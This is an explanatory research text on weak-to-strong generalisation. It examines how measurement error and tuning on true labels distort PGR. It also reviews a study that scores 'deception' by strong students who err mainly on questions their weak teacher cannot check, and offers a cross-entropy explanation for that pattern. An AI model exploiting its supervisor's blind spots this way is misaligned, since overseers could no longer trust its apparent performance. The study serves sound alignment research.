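In another Anthropic project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents looked for training methods and data that reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, on public benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure how well a student learns from a weaker teacher.

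### What a one-point error does to PGR

The table shows how a measurement error affects PGR when the gap between teacher and ceiling is wide and when it is narrow. In both rows, the student has recovered exactly half the gap, but its measured accuracy is one percentage point too low or too high.

| Teacher | Ceiling | Student | True PGR | PGR if one point too low | PGR if one point too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
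| 60% | 85% | 72.5% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 83% | 81.5% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

A one-point error changes performance gap recovered (PGR) by 0.04 when the gap is 25 points, but by 0.33 when the gap is 3 points, which is enough to make an ordinary loss look useless or excellent.

The measured accuracies of the teacher and ceiling contain errors too. If the gap is G points and the true PGR is r, overstating the teacher's accuracy by one point lowers PGR by about (1 − r)/G, and overstating the ceiling's accuracy by one point lowers PGR by about r/G. If all three measurements have independent errors of about one point and PGR is 0.50, the typical error in PGR is about 0.05 for a gap of 25 points and 0.41 for a gap of 3. Testing all three models on the same questions usually reduces this error, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers all the scores together.

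In the ImageNet comparison, the adaptive confidence loss had a PGR 0.06 higher than distillation's. This is only 0.19 points of accuracy, because the weak model and the strong ceiling were 3.17 points apart. Reporting the weak, weak-to-strong and strong-ceiling accuracies alongside PGR makes such cases easy to spot.

The plotting code from Burns and colleagues excludes pairs in which the teacher is at least as accurate as the ceiling, but this only partly reduces the instability. A pair with a gap of 0.1 points is still included, and a one-point error there changes PGR by 10. The median limits the influence of such extreme values, any one of which could dominate an average.

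PGR values from different studies may also measure different things. EleutherAI calculated PGR from the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the student scores a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. If a student gives every "yes" question a probability of 0.40 and every "no" question 0.20, its area is a perfect 1, but it answers "no" every time and is only 50% accurate on balanced data. A loss that corrected this bias would raise accuracy without changing the area. The confidence loss could do this through its balanced threshold, and EleutherAI's measure would not reflect the improvement.

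### Settings chosen with true labels

A new loss usually adds a setting, such as the weight α, an exponent or a cutoff for discarding labels. Trying several values and reporting the best favours the new loss even if it is no better than cross-entropy. Suppose ten settings are equally good and their measured accuracies vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten scores on average about 1.5 points above its true accuracy. This adds 0.06 to PGR when the gap is 25 points and 0.51 when it is 3 points. Running each setting with several seeds reduces this bias, but many studies use three seeds or only one.

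Choosing α separately for each dataset gives the confidence loss a further advantage. At α = 0 it is identical to cross-entropy, so if 0 is one of the options and the experimenter picks the value with the highest test score, the confidence loss cannot score lower than cross-entropy. Without true labels, an experimenter could not choose α this way, and the confidence loss could score lower.

In the OpenAI experiments with large gaps, choosing the stopping point with true labels helped naive fine-tuning more than it helped the confidence loss. Stopping both this way would therefore understate the practical advantage of the confidence loss by about 0.10 in PGR. EleutherAI avoided this problem by using the same kind of weak validation labels to choose the stopping point for every loss.

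A fairer test would fix every setting on one group of datasets and measure the result on another. Burns and colleagues approximated this with held-out datasets and a held-out model. Wen and colleagues approximated it by applying finished methods to mathematics and code, although they allowed further tuning there. The test still needs true labels for the first group, and it works only if the best settings carry over to tasks that people cannot check.

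### What average accuracy hides

Suppose a teacher can judge 60 of 100 questions reliably and is unsure about the other 40. One student answers 54 of the 60 and 26 of the 40 correctly. Another answers all 60 correctly but only 20 of the 40. Both are 80% accurate and have the same PGR. A supervisor who checked only the questions the teacher understands would prefer the second student, although it does no better than guessing on the rest.

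*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a competing goal causes students to fail mainly on such questions. The weak labels taught the student to choose the more harmless of two responses. In one version, the loss also rewarded harmful choices. In a more realistic version, the student trained at the same time on 4,000 comparisons with true labels for helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

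The researchers also trained a student without the competing goal and counted the questions that this student answered correctly but the student with the competing goal got wrong. They treated a question as known to a model if, after training on true labels, the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. Their "deception score" is the share of these errors that fall on questions known to the strong model but not to the teacher.

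The first experiments used cross-entropy to train reward models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2 model. Scores were higher when the student was more capable or the teacher was less capable.

The score is the share of a student's new errors that fall on questions only the strong model knew, so a student can have a high score and still make few errors. A student with 40 new errors, 20 of them on such questions, has a score of 0.5. A student with 400 new errors, 80 of them on such questions, has a score of only 0.2 but makes four times as many of the errors that worry the researchers. Yang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

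For the version with an explicit reward, cross-entropy offers a simpler explanation of this pattern than deception, which would suggest that the student detects and exploits the limits of its teacher's knowledge. Let q be the teacher's probability for the harmless response and p the student's. When p is below 0.5, the added term changes the gradient from p − q to 1.5p − q, which is zero at p = q/1.5. That point is below 0.5 whenever q is below 0.75. A student that leans towards the harmful response will therefore stay there if the teacher is unsure, but the label will correct it if the teacher is confident and right. The researchers happened to use the same 0.75 boundary to define what the teacher knows. Halving the reward for harmful choices lowers the boundary to 0.625, and the measured deception scores were indeed lower.

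Inherited doubt may also explain the version with helpfulness data. For a question about stealing electricity, a GPT-2 teacher gave the harmless response a probability of 0.43, while Mistral-7B gave it 0.99 after training on true labels. Trained on the teacher's choices, Mistral gave it 0.53, so a modest effect from the helpfulness data was enough to change its answer, lowering the probability to 0.30. Yang and colleagues argue that stronger students are more prone to deceive, citing scores that rose faster than the share of questions known only to the strong model. The faster rise makes it unlikely that the growing number of such questions is the whole cause, but it doesn't rule out inherited doubt.

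Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with DPO and SimPO, a similar preference loss that needs no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. Both losses use hard labels, so the student isn't trained on the teacher's probabilities. With SimPO, students were also less accurate than the two smallest GPT-2 teachers, whereas most reward models trained with cross-entropy beat their teachers. The preference experiments also used a different training procedure, so the loss may not explain this difference.

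In the reward-modelling task, the researchers also multiplied cross-entropy by |2q − 1|, which gives less weight to labels the teacher is unsure about. A label of q = 0.55, for example, keeps a tenth of its weight. This had little effect on the deception scores, perhaps because a label with less weight also does less to counteract the competing goal on those questions. In the preference task, training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not solve the problem either. Training an intermediate model first and using it as the final teacher lowered the scores somewhat, but this changes the labels rather than the loss.

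Yang and colleagues did not test the confidence loss or the reversed divergences. In the electricity example, where the student is at 0.53, a confidence loss with α = 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5 would set a target of 0.86. This would move the student away from 0.5, where a small change can flip its answer. But if the helpfulness data moved the student below 0.5 first, the target would fall to 0.11 and the same loss would reinforce the harmful choice.
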